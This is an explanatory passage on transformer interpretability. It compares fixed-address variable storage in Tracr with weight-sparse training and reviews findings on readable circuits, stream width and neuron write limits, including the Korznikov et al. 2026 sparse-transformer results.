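Tracr and Transformer Programs give each variable a fixed location in the stream, which any number of later modules may read. Weight-sparse training instead limits how many dimensions of the stream each neuron can use, and which ones it uses is learned during training. Several neurons may write to the same dimension, so the stream doesn't have to widen with every new variable. The variables also don't have to be discrete. For example, the nesting circuit stores depth as the size of a number.

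In the quotation circuit, training produced something close to fixed addresses anyway, with one dimension for the location of the quotation mark and another for its type. The two constraints can also be combined. In some early models, Gao and colleagues stored positions in extra stream dimensions that layers could read from but not write to. They found that this improved interpretability and made the activations inside attention heads sparser.

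### How much sharing is left

The readable circuits show that adding outputs to one stream does not by itself make a model unreadable. However, Gao and colleagues' tokenizer has 2,048 tokens, the same number as the stream's dimensions in most of their models, so every token could have its own dimension, unlike in Llama 3 8B. The dense table of next-token scores also removes some of the information the stream would otherwise have to carry. Widening the model made its circuits smaller even with the same number of nonzero weights. But it also left each neuron with fewer connections, so width may not fully explain the smaller circuits.

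Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a harder test, with a narrower stream. In *Sparse Transformer*, they trained five-layer models on children's stories with a stream of width 256 and ordinary dense weights. In one, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can write to the stream at any token. Given a description of one of these neurons, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron was active on new text 86.6% of the time. The figure was 66.7% for a model with as many neurons but no limit on how many could write, and 60.5% for a smaller one with the same loss. All three models had the same stream width, so the improvement did not come from a wider stream.

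By the last layer, up to 40 neurons have written to this stream. If their directions were random and their outputs equally strong, the noise in reading one of them would be √(40/256), or about 0.4 times the signal. So a neuron's output can be readable even when many other neurons have written to the stream.

Two of these MLPs have 67 million virtual weights between them, and practically none are zero because the matrices are dense. Korznikov and colleagues traced circuits for one prompt at a time, with a median of 12 neurons per circuit, and did not try to interpret the virtual weights. They also set all neurons outside each circuit to zero, the kind of deletion that misled Drori.

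So far, researchers have found readable connections that hold across prompts mainly in models with wide streams and very few connections per neuron. To test how much width matters, they could keep four connections on each side of a neuron and narrow the stream from 2,048 dimensions to 256. If the connections were placed at random, the share of nonzero virtual weights would rise from 0.8% to about 6%, and researchers could check whether the circuits also grow.
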